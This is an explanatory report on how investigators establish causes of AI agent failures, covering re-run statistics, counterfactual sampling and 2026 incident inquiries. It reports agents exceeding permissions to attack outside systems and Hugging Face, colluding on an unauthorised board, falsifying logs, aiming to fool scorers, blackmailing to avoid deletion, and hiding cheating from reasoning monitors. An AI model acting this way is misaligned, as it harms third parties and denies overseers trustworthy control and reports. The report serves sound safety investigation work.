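Companies run agents far more often than investigators can re-run them. Suppose the purchasing agent handles 100,000 payments a year and sends one in 10,000 to the wrong account. It would make about ten wrong payments a year, yet there is a 97 per cent chance that 300 re-runs would produce none. Investigators should expect this, because they examine a run only after something unusual has happened.

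A failed attempt to reproduce the payment only limits how common the behaviour can be under the conditions of the re-runs. It doesn't show that the log is false or that the model was not at fault. The re-run conditions may differ from the original ones in ways nobody recorded. For example, the compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025 could appear or disappear depending on whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

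The investigator can check the conditions by repeating a part of the agent's work that went normally. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* recommends measuring how often restored runs agree with live ones before changing anything. The invoice the purchasing agent paid correctly on 3 June would be a good test, using the versions in use that day. If the restored agent can't find the supplier's email in that test either, the fault is in the restoration.

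If the company has logged everything that exact re-execution requires, the output should be identical, so a single difference is enough to show that some record is wrong or missing. The cause might be an unrecorded software update, an incomplete context or an altered log entry. The investigator can start from the first token that differs, without needing hundreds of runs.

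## How can investigators find out what would have changed the outcome?

Suppose the investigator in the fictional payment case can now reproduce the mistake. When the purchasing agent is given the supplier's email again, it sometimes sends the 48,000 euros to a haulage firm instead of the supplier. The email lists both the supplier's account, ending in 4415, and the haulage firm's, ending in 7702. One sentence asks customers to pay delivery charges to the haulage firm. The investigator suspects that this sentence led the agent to send the whole amount there, and wants to know whether the agent would have paid the supplier without it.

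### The but-for test

Lawyers and accident investigators often ask whether the harm would have happened without a particular factor. If it wouldn't have, the factor counts as a cause. This test works for most ordinary accidents, but it gives the wrong answer when a second cause would have produced the same harm.

Removing one possible cause at a time can miss a cause when another would have produced the same outcome. The textbook example is two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either would have destroyed it alone. In the payment case, suppose the agent's stored memory also gives 7702 as the supplier's account, and the agent would act on either source. It would still pay the wrong account if the investigator removed only the email or only the memory, so neither would seem to matter. The investigator has to remove both at once to see that they do. *If we had a misalignment warning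 shot*, an essay on how to investigate the behaviour of AI models, lists this among the common pitfalls of such experiments.

The test also fails when one cause acts before another can, which philosophers call pre-emption. Suppose a clerk had scheduled the same wrong payment for the next morning, but cancelled it on seeing that the agent had already paid. Without the agent's payment, the company would still have lost the money a day later, even though the agent caused the actual loss. One solution, proposed by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, is to remove the agent's payment but keep the clerk's payment cancelled, as it actually was. The company then keeps its money, which shows that the agent's payment caused the loss. Preventing a repeat also requires fixing the clerk's mistake.

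Why-Because Analysis, which Winfield and colleagues used for their fictional care robot, applies the but-for test to every link in an accident. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, developed it in the 1990s. For the lost payment, it would go roughly like this:

1. Write down the harm, which is that the company lost 48,000 euros.
2. List the events and conditions without which this would not have happened. The agent paid account 7702, and nobody noticed in time to recall the money.
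3. Do the same for each item on the list. The agent paid 7702 because the model wrote that number and because no software compared it with the supplier's file.
4. For each event, ask whether its listed causes were enough to bring it about. If they weren't, something is missing from the graph.

The last step is difficult with a language model. The model wrote 7702 after reading the email, but it usually writes 4415 after reading the same email. No further fact about the email or the software will complete the list, because the output depended partly on a random draw.

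### Keeping the random draw and changing the input

Pearl answers questions about a single occasion in three steps:

1. Infer the hidden conditions from what happened.
2. Change one factor.
3. Predict the outcome under the inferred conditions.

An ordinary re-run skips step 1. If the investigator deletes the sentence and starts the agent again, the outcome depends on new random numbers. The result is evidence of what the agent tends to do without the sentence, but not of what it would have done on 17 June with that day's random numbers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) builds on this distinction.

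A technique called Gumbel-max sampling makes step 1 possible by separating the random numbers from the model's probabilities. For each token that could come next, the software adds a random number to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the token i with the largest log(pᵢ) + gᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, and gᵢ is a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided. Token i is chosen with probability pᵢ. An investigator can therefore keep the values of gᵢ, change the context, and see which token is chosen with the new probabilities.

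In this example, each account number counts as one token, and the random numbers are invented:

| Account | Random number | Total with the sentence | Total without the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7702 | 2.1 | 0.39 (probability 18%) | −1.81 (probability 2%) |
| 4415 | 0.1 | −0.10 (probability 82%) | 0.08 (probability 98%) |

Account 7702 wins with the sentence, but 4415 wins when the sentence is removed and the random numbers stay the same, so the sentence changed the outcome on this occasion. If the random number for 7702 had been 4.5, 7702 would have won either way, and deleting the sentence would not have helped.

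The method relies on an assumption called counterfactual stability. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates it with a model that gives token A a probability of 60 per cent and token B 40 per cent, and picks A. If a change to the input raises A to 70 per cent, the model must pick A again. Investigators can't confirm this assumption from the model's outputs, because other ways of drawing tokens produce the same probabilities but could pick a different token after the change. The assumption is safe only if the software that served the model used Gumbel-max sampling.

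If nobody saved the random numbers, an investigator can use an algorithm from *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* to generate sets of numbers consistent with the observed output. Many sets fit, so the answer is a probability. In the payment example, the model picks 7702 again without the sentence in 11 per cent of the sets that fit, but in only 2 per cent of ordinary re-runs without the sentence. The first figure is higher because the sets that fit are those that favoured 7702 in the original run. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the method always raises the chances of the observed token in this way.

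Investigators will seldom be able to use this method on a commercial agent, because it requires the probabilities of all the candidate tokens in both contexts, and many providers don't supply them. Long outputs are also a problem, because if the altered run contains one extra word, every later random number applies to a different place in the text. Investigators can instead compare many ordinary re-runs, which is less exact but much easier.

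### Was the sentence necessary?

Suppose the investigator runs the agent 100 times with the original email and 100 times without the sentence, which is enough for a failure this common. The agent pays the wrong account 18 times with the sentence and twice without it. The difference is 16 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of

16 ± 1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82/100 + 0.02 × 0.98/100) × 100

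or about 8 to 24 points. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation of the difference.

This describes the agent's tendency. The company wants to know about one payment, which did go wrong with the sentence there. Pearl's probability of necessity is the chance that such a payment would have gone right without it. If removing the sentence never causes a wrong payment, the formula is

PN = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.18 − 0.02) / 0.18 ≈ 0.89

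where p₁ is the failure rate with the sentence and p₀ the rate without it.

The formula is easier to understand if one imagines repeating each of the 100 original runs with the same random numbers but without the sentence. Removing the sentence never causes a mistake, so the two runs that still fail must be among the 18 that failed before. The other 16 now succeed, and 16 out of 18 is about 0.89.

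The assumption could be wrong here, because the sentence explains whose account 7702 is, and without it the agent might occasionally take 7702 for the supplier's own. In that case, one or both of the two remaining failures would be new, and removing the sentence would have corrected more than 16 of the original 18. So 0.89 is the lowest possible value if the two failure rates are right.

The rates are the weaker part of the calculation. The estimate depends heavily on a count of only two wrong payments without the sentence, and a standard approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.53 to 0.97. An investigator could fairly report that the sentence was probably necessary, but would need more re-runs to defend a figure near 0.9.

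Deleting a sentence also shortens the email and moves the rest of the text, which could itself affect the failure rate, so a careful investigator would delete a harmless sentence of the same length in a separate test and check that the rate stays near 18 per cent. The deletion may also be incomplete, for example if an older message quoted at the bottom of the email repeats the request.

The probability of 0.89 doesn't measure the sentence's share of the blame. The agent paid correctly in 82 runs with the sentence, so the sentence was far from sufficient to cause a wrong payment. Checking each account against the supplier's file would have stopped all 18 wrong payments, so the lack of that check was also a cause, with a probability of necessity of 1. The company can fix this second cause by adding the check, but it has no control over how suppliers write emails.

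### Changing one factor in a crash

Crash investigators have an advantage because they can use the laws of motion to predict what would have happened. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software delayed braking for one second after it had determined that the pedestrian was in the car's path. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 23 metres from her. If it had braked hard at once, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, it would have reached her at about 15 mph instead of 39, and about half a second later. This estimate ignores the time brakes need to take effect. Removing the delay alone might not have prevented the impact, but would probably have made it much less severe.

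Waymo has tried a larger change, replacing a driver. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and in each simulation put Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. In 52 simulations it replaced the driver who had set off the crash, and no crash occurred. In 39 it replaced the other driver. It avoided the crash in 32 of these, made it less severe in four, and made no difference in three, where another vehicle hit the car it was driving from behind.

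Waymo was testing its own product, and the result depends on how accurately the researchers reconstructed each crash. Any simulation of this kind also has to assume how the other driver would have reacted to the change. That problem is worse for a purchasing agent. A car's path changes only slightly in half a second, but if the agent had asked the supplier a question instead of paying, investigators would have to make up the supplier's reply.

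### Finding the step that went wrong

An investigator could change thousands of things in a long run, so they first need to know where to look. Researchers have tried to automate this search. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as using the transcript of a failed run to find the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. The software is scored on step accuracy, the share of runs in which it names the right step, and on agent accuracy, the share in which it names the right agent, which is easier.

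*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the best-known test of how well a method can identify the agent and the step responsible for a failure. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), the test's 184 failed runs come from two systems of cooperating agents, both using GPT-4o. In the 2025 study, the best method for finding the agent was right in 53.5 per cent of cases, and the best method for finding the step was right in only 14.2 per cent.

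*DeFA* (2026) reports newer results for a simple method in which a language model reads the run one step at a time. Depending on the model, it found the exact step in 22 to 27 per cent of cases and came within three steps in about 60 per cent. *DeFA* uses this method as a baseline for more elaborate ones, so software may be able to do better. A result within three steps would help an investigator, who could then experiment on seven steps instead of hundreds.

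The labels in the original data are uncertain because people decided which error was decisive by reading the transcripts. A larger successor, Who&When Pro, avoids this by starting from runs that succeeded. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers inserted a single controlled error into each run and kept only the 12,326 cases where this turned success into failure. Each label therefore passes the but-for test. But a real agent may go wrong gradually, with no single point of error, or make two mistakes that are each enough to ruin the task.

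Identifying the step where an agent failed doesn't explain why it failed, so *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a language model grade both the reason given for each failure and the action proposed in place of the one the agent took. An investigator can also test the reason by correcting the suspected step and rerunning the agent from there.

### Testing explanations of a model's behaviour

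Some investigators want to know whether a model did something harmful by mistake or knowingly went against its instructions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was only trying to speed up the program, a simple rule that blocks deletions until a user approves them may be enough to prevent a repeat, but a model that meant to escape monitoring would look for a way around that rule.

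The essay calls this kind of work model forensics. *Model Incrimination* (2026), by the same authors, sets out a two-step method. Investigators read the model's reasoning trace for possible explanations, then test these by changing the prompt or the surroundings. The researchers tried this in six test environments where models behaved in worrying ways. Nobody knows the true reason for a model's action, so they looked for separate experiments that supported the same explanation.

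In one case, they asked the model Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to some code. The code already contained many errors, and these blocked the model from saving its work. In 13 per cent of runs the model got round the check instead of fixing them, against its instructions. Its reasoning often mentioned that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. The researchers tested whether it was really avoiding effort:

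- If so, it should take the shortcut less often when there are fewer errors. The rate fell steadily as they removed errors.
- If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes recommend leaving the errors when asked about the same situation in the third person. It never did.
- If it knew that the user would object, it might try to hide the shortcut. The researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and it did not choose a narrower review after cheating.

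The investigators concluded that the model was avoiding effort, but found no substantial evidence that it knew it was going against the user's wishes. The second conclusion is weaker because it depends on something that didn't happen, possibly because the model suspected a test or failed to understand that a narrow review would hide the shortcut.

*Model Incrimination* also concludes that frontier models are strategic when they exploit flaws in how a task is scored, while weaker models are not. The essay describes ten cases, from several research groups, in which behaviour that looked sinister had a more ordinary explanation. These are four of them:

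| Behaviour | Suspected reason | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking copies the answers to sample questions into its solution | Deliberate cheating | It stops if it has to note after each turn whether it is at risk of doing this |
| DeepSeek R1 does badly on a maths test | Hiding its ability | It often takes a document about the consequences of high scores as an instruction to score low |
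| Claude Opus 4.1 blackmails people who plan to delete it | Self-preservation | The rate falls from 86 to 18 per cent without a prompt that tells it to consider its own goals |
| Gemini 3 Pro breaks a rule to use only one tool | Deception | It obeys if the instructions also cover what to do when that tool fails |

These explanations don't excuse the models. A company whose agent resorts to blackmail because of one line in a prompt still has a serious problem, though it now knows which line to remove. The essay's cases were chosen to show that benign explanations are common, so they can't be used to estimate how often such explanations apply.

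### Re-running real incidents

In 2026 investigators used the same approach on incidents that affected real people and companies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

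Anthropic restarted three of the models from points in the original transcripts, after editing what they had just read. Another Claude model invented the results of any new tool calls, so nothing reached the real internet. For Claude Opus 4.7, which had mistaken a real company for its fictional target, the edits gave a clear answer:

| Edit to the transcript | Re-runs in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company's system |
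|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A domain record that shows an established business | 67% |
| A banner that forbids access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
| A note from the operator that forbids access | 0% |

Evidence that the model lacked permission changed the outcome, but evidence that the company was real did not. This matches the model's reasoning, which described the target as real but part of the exercise. A clear list of permitted targets would probably have prevented this attack.

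Mythos 5 responded differently. When it was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that the internet was real led it to acknowledge this possibility in about 88 per cent of re-runs, up from about 11 per cent. But it still went ahead about as often as before, in some 45 per cent of re-runs. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when a line stated unambiguously that the server was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 per cent of cases.

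Whether a warning would have stopped Mythos 5 also depended on when it came. The model stopped in 90 per cent of re-runs when the last message before a harmful action reminded it to touch only the systems named in its task, but in only 40 per cent when the same reminder came three turns earlier.

Re-runs can also show that a good outcome was lucky. An unreleased Anthropic research model attacked an outside system, recognised a real company's name and stopped. When Anthropic restarted it from that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of re-runs. An investigator with only the transcript might have concluded that its caution worked.

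In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5 when the model tried to slip malicious code into a real person's software project. It also created fake accounts to press that person to accept the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI's researchers wanted to know whether the model attacked because it thought the person was a simulated character, as its reasoning suggested.

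In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary that the scaffold had made of the earlier part of the run. Each edit added a piece of evidence that the person was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, if asked, that an attack would be out of bounds and do harm. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every observed run, even after 16 edits. They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

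If the mistaken belief had been the cause, correcting it should have reduced the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning was probably "motivated", meaning that it tended towards whatever conclusion let the model continue the task. They think the training may have favoured completing tasks too strongly, but acknowledge their evidence for this is indirect.

In all these experiments, the model starts with its own earlier actions, or a summary of them, in its context. Anthropic warns that a model may go on misbehaving partly because it has already begun, so a re-run from a late point can underestimate the effect of giving the model better information at the start. The experiments also require access to the model, which outside investigators lacked in the 2026 inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

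### Reasoning traces as evidence

Investigators would struggle without reasoning traces. The ideas that Kimi was avoiding effort and that Mythos 5 believed its targets were simulations both came from the models' traces. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that even a tool that could answer any yes-or-no question about a model would not replace the trace, because an investigator would still have to think of the right question.

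Anthropic's first public account of its incidents shows the danger of relying on reasoning traces alone. In July 2026, it used those traces to claim that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. It had since shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's original tool calls, one at a time, and the copies judged 79 per cent of those results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had drawn that conclusion in only 1 per cent of its actions.

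A misleading trace can also cause errors in software that reads it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about half of the actions when it was not shown the reasoning. An investigator could likewise assess the actions before reading the model's justification.

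Training can make a model's reasoning trace less informative. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model trained on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. The model was penalised whenever a second model found signs of cheating in its reasoning. With enough of this training, it still cheated, but its reasoning no longer showed it.

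If an investigator finds no sign of cheating in a model's reasoning trace, how much that tells them depends on how the developer trained the model. The developer should therefore record whether the reasoning text was ever scored during training, deliberately or by accident. Baker and colleagues recommend that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on that text.

Questioning a model after the event is no more reliable. According to The Decoder, when AISI asked models about cheating in its cybersecurity tests, their answers described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases. Answers also vary with the wording of the question: 13 per cent of Mythos 5's answers to an ordinary question acknowledged possible harm, compared with 27 per cent when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read.

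An investigator can test whether a piece of reasoning affected an action by changing the reasoning and re-running the model. Anthropic did this with the research model that had stopped its attack. The model backed off in every re-run when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and never when they began it with a statement that everything was simulated. This model's written conclusion could therefore determine what it did next, but Mythos 5's behaviour mostly stayed the same when its stated view changed. Investigators therefore have to repeat the test for each model and incident.

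### When a replay looks like a test

The hardest objection to all these experiments is that a model may behave differently if it suspects a test, and such suspicion is now common. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Järviniemi and colleagues found that several models often raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

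Re-runs can underestimate or overestimate the failure rate. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual, while one that decides its surroundings are fake may behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercises, every run in which Mythos 5 did severe harm also contained reasoning that something about the situation was fake. That conclusion was wrong in the original incidents but is right in a simulation, so the re-run differs from the incident in the factor that investigators want to study.

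A new model can also look safer than it is if it suspects that it is being tested. In 100 scenarios that AISI based on its incident, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs and its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent. But the newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the improvement to better training.

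Investigators are concerned with the model that ran on the day, which may be less likely to suspect a test than its successors. Only 2 per cent of Mythos 5's runs in those scenarios mentioned a possible alignment test. But when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 per cent of its answers mentioned alignment, so the absence of any mention in the trace doesn't prove that a model would fail to recognise a test.

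Researchers sometimes keep only the runs in which the model doesn't mention a test. Anthropic chose the main case studies in another of its audits this way, but describes this as "far from enough" to rule out subtler forms of awareness. Filtering can also distort the sample, because the runs kept may differ from the rest in other ways. If the model mentions a test in nearly every run, few remain. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its reconstruction of the incident because the model recognised the simulation too often for the researchers to trust the results.

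A replay is harder to recognise if it uses the original context and tool results. In the payment case, the only artificial part would be the dummy payment service, which should reply in the same format as the real one.

Comparing failure rates is also safer than relying on a single rate when the agent may suspect that the situation is staged. If it is equally suspicious with and without the sentence in the email, both failure rates may fall but still differ clearly. The comparison fails if suspicion removes the mistake altogether or if the edit itself looks suspicious. The investigator can check for this by adding hints that the situation is real or staged and measuring how much the failure rate changes.

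Some researchers look for suspicion in a model's internal activity instead of in its words. Anthropic used software that translates this activity into sentences. In 19 per cent of the actions where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the translation contained a sign that they were real. But the software can invent things, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

Whether the model suspects a test matters much less when investigators are testing changes to the ordinary software around it. A payment service that rejects any account missing from the supplier's file would have blocked the transfer to 7702 whatever the model suspected, and an investigator can confirm this by resending the recorded request to the service. Anthropic similarly believes that its own incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

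## What happened when outsiders investigated the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outsiders examine the agents' logs. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which researches AI safety. The investigators had the agents' reasoning traces and a copy of the agents' messages, but they couldn't run the main model again.

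The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of test tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. By an oversight, an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found they could leave messages for one another on an internal server, and used this unauthorised message board to look for ways to cheat together. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how OpenAI would score their work. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

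### The terms

METR and Redwood reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. It limited the inquiry to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the key actions, and in what order?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they work together, and how?
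7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The other six resemble questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to ask what "motives" drove an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. The agreement covered the agents' reasoning but not how training had produced it, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

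OpenAI also set the period the inquiry covered, from 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they broke further into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the inquiry covered neither. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs.

The investigators could publish the general scope and terms of the agreement, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it in the report. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

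### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The plan was a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and they spent six days on its premises in all.

| Visit | Transcripts of agents' runs | State of the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then some 200 more | Too little time and information for confident conclusions |
| 5 and 6 August | The same set of about 285 | Main kinds of message identified, but most of the attack was missing from the set |
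| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 | Nearly all the agents on the message board identified |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Such a search tends to find the agents that carried out the attack and miss those that organised the work or first began looking for ways to cheat. To test the set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen were about the attack, and the investigators could find the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25 per cent of them to the set.

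OpenAI then used a simpler rule, collecting every ExploitGym run by the two models between 7 and 13 July in which the board's address appeared. This gave 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. The rule was an improvement partly because everyone could tell that it would miss agents that never touched the main board.

The new transcripts showed that "PHASEONE", a word in the messages that the investigators had taken for a stage of a joint project, was a name. An agent that used it had issued about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators also discovered on this visit that agents had falsified some of their own records. Neither fact would have been in the report if the inquiry had ended after the planned two days.

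They then repeated the test with another 100 random messages. They found the exact action that produced 93 of them, and the agent but not the action for six more. Wijk and colleagues conclude that their records covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, and a bit over 90 per cent of the activity itself. The sample is small for such claims, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 94.5 to 99.8 per cent for the agents and 86 to 97 per cent for the actions. It also came only from the main board, so it doesn't measure how much the agents said elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95 per cent of the messages they exchanged through that server, and a few agents also used outside services.

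Any investigator who relies on a company's selection of logs could use this test. The sample has to come from a second record of the same events, which in this case was the board.

### Reconstructing the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no timestamps for the thousands of actions in between. OpenAI said it couldn't recover those timestamps with the time and computing power available. Without them, the investigators couldn't tell which of two agents had an idea first, or line up a transcript with the messages on the board.

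They used moments when an agent happened to see the time, for instance because it had run a command that prints the date. For an action between two such moments, they assumed that every step took equally long:

t = t₁ + (k/n) × (t₂ − t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the two known times, n is the number of steps between them, and k is the number of steps from the first known time to the action. If an agent saw 14:00 and then, 60 steps later, 14:30, the twentieth step is estimated at 14:10. The estimate is wrong if one of the steps ran a program for 20 minutes.

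To check the method, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimated each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so this test favours the easy cases. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, ten with known times and ten with estimates. The known times were right to within a few seconds and the estimates to within a few minutes.

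The investigators' time estimates are accurate enough to show that hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face on 11 July, but sometimes too rough to show which agent acted first. One agent's tampering appeared to predate the message board, but the investigators think the date is probably wrong. Recording the time in every log entry would have taken very little effort and saved them from having to estimate it.

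### Missing evidence

The biggest gap in the investigation was the lack of access to the main model. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI calls its "highly persistent internal model", and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on public sale. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, and it told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that nobody could restart an agent with one thing changed. OpenAI also redacted some details of how it had trained and used the model.

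Most transcripts had small gaps. An agent's container, the isolated computer environment in which it worked, sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased the most recent part of the transcript. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 3 to 4 per cent of the activity was lost this way. Other transcripts ended early. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool-call records that the agents had falsified. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

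OpenAI had destroyed some older evidence during a repair. The agents' traffic caused an outage on 4 July, which led to a security investigation the next day. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the server software, which wiped an earlier message board. The outside investigators saw only one transcript from before that date and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they weren't missing any critical steps.

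The copy of the main board dates from 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that held it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had altered the board, but they couldn't rule it out. A tamper-evident log with an outside copy might have allowed them to.

Nobody has explained why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, about 01:30 on 12 July. They included all 11 agents the investigators' software had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process shut them down. OpenAI's server logs might contain the answer, but the investigators couldn't search its systems and could only ask for data.

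### AI models as readers of evidence

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. They searched the complete set 12 times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. In each search, the model picked out relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote its conclusions. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of which the investigators had no time to read. The process was also expensive, at about $300 per transcript.

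The readers made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception found none of the falsified records, and a later search for tampering missed a case by the agent that had founded the message board. Results also depended on how a search defined its target. Under a narrow definition, at least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches with a looser definition gave a figure of around 50 per cent.

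A more serious worry is that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The first reader didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The second suggested that the first may have been too critical, since other agents on the board had approved the plan. The investigators saw no outright lies in the analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed one.

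They believe that a person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available. Both claims are plausible. Future investigators could at least measure the problem. They could hide transcripts with known misconduct among the others and count how many the reader finds, or have a model from a different developer read the same sample. An open-weight model could do this on the company's own computers, so no confidential text would have to leave the company.

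### What the evidence could support

| Finding | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents communicated on the board | The messages themselves, nearly all traceable to a writer | Agents also used a few other channels |
| About 700 joined the attack | GPT-5.6 Sol's labels for all transcripts | Limited checks by hand |
| Agents knew the attack was outside their task | Their reasoning in 10 to 30 transcripts | Small sample |
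| Most wanted information about the scoring | Reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour | Nobody inspected the labels closely |
| No agent alerted a human | A search of all transcripts, which found three to six agents that considered it | The search may have missed cases |
| Agents rarely tried to deceive humans | Searches of all transcripts | A few serious cases could have escaped them |

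The finding about motives is better supported than its row suggests. Of the 100 agents, 97 showed an interest in the scoring and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' runs, so the labels alone don't separate the two motives well. But the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers within hours of setting up the board, two days before they began attacking Hugging Face in force, so stolen answers would have gained them little. They believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating, and they wanted to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the correct answers.

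An obvious experiment is to tell the agents that nobody will read their transcripts and see whether they still attack, but it would have required the research model.

The same limitation applies to the answer to OpenAI's own question about ExploitGym's role. Wijk and colleagues argue that impossible tasks drive agents to look for ways to cheat, and that tasks about software flaws lead them to explore the server they download the software from. The transcripts fit this account. But the investigators didn't give the same model tasks it could solve, so they can't say how much of the behaviour would have remained. They could have tried a version of this test with GPT-5.6 Sol, which they had access to, though it accounted for only one agent in 20.

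### How independent was the inquiry?

Critics of the inquiry object that OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the evidence and could cut material from the report. OpenAI will also decide whether to let METR investigate the next incident. The critics add that, without experiments, the investigators could describe what the agents did but not establish why.

Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions on the first point. They stress that OpenAI answered questions openly, let them talk to nine researchers in some depth and collected more data when they asked. They largely agree with the second point, and reply that the causes in training were outside the agreed scope. Unusually, they also admit that they knew a damaging report could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction.

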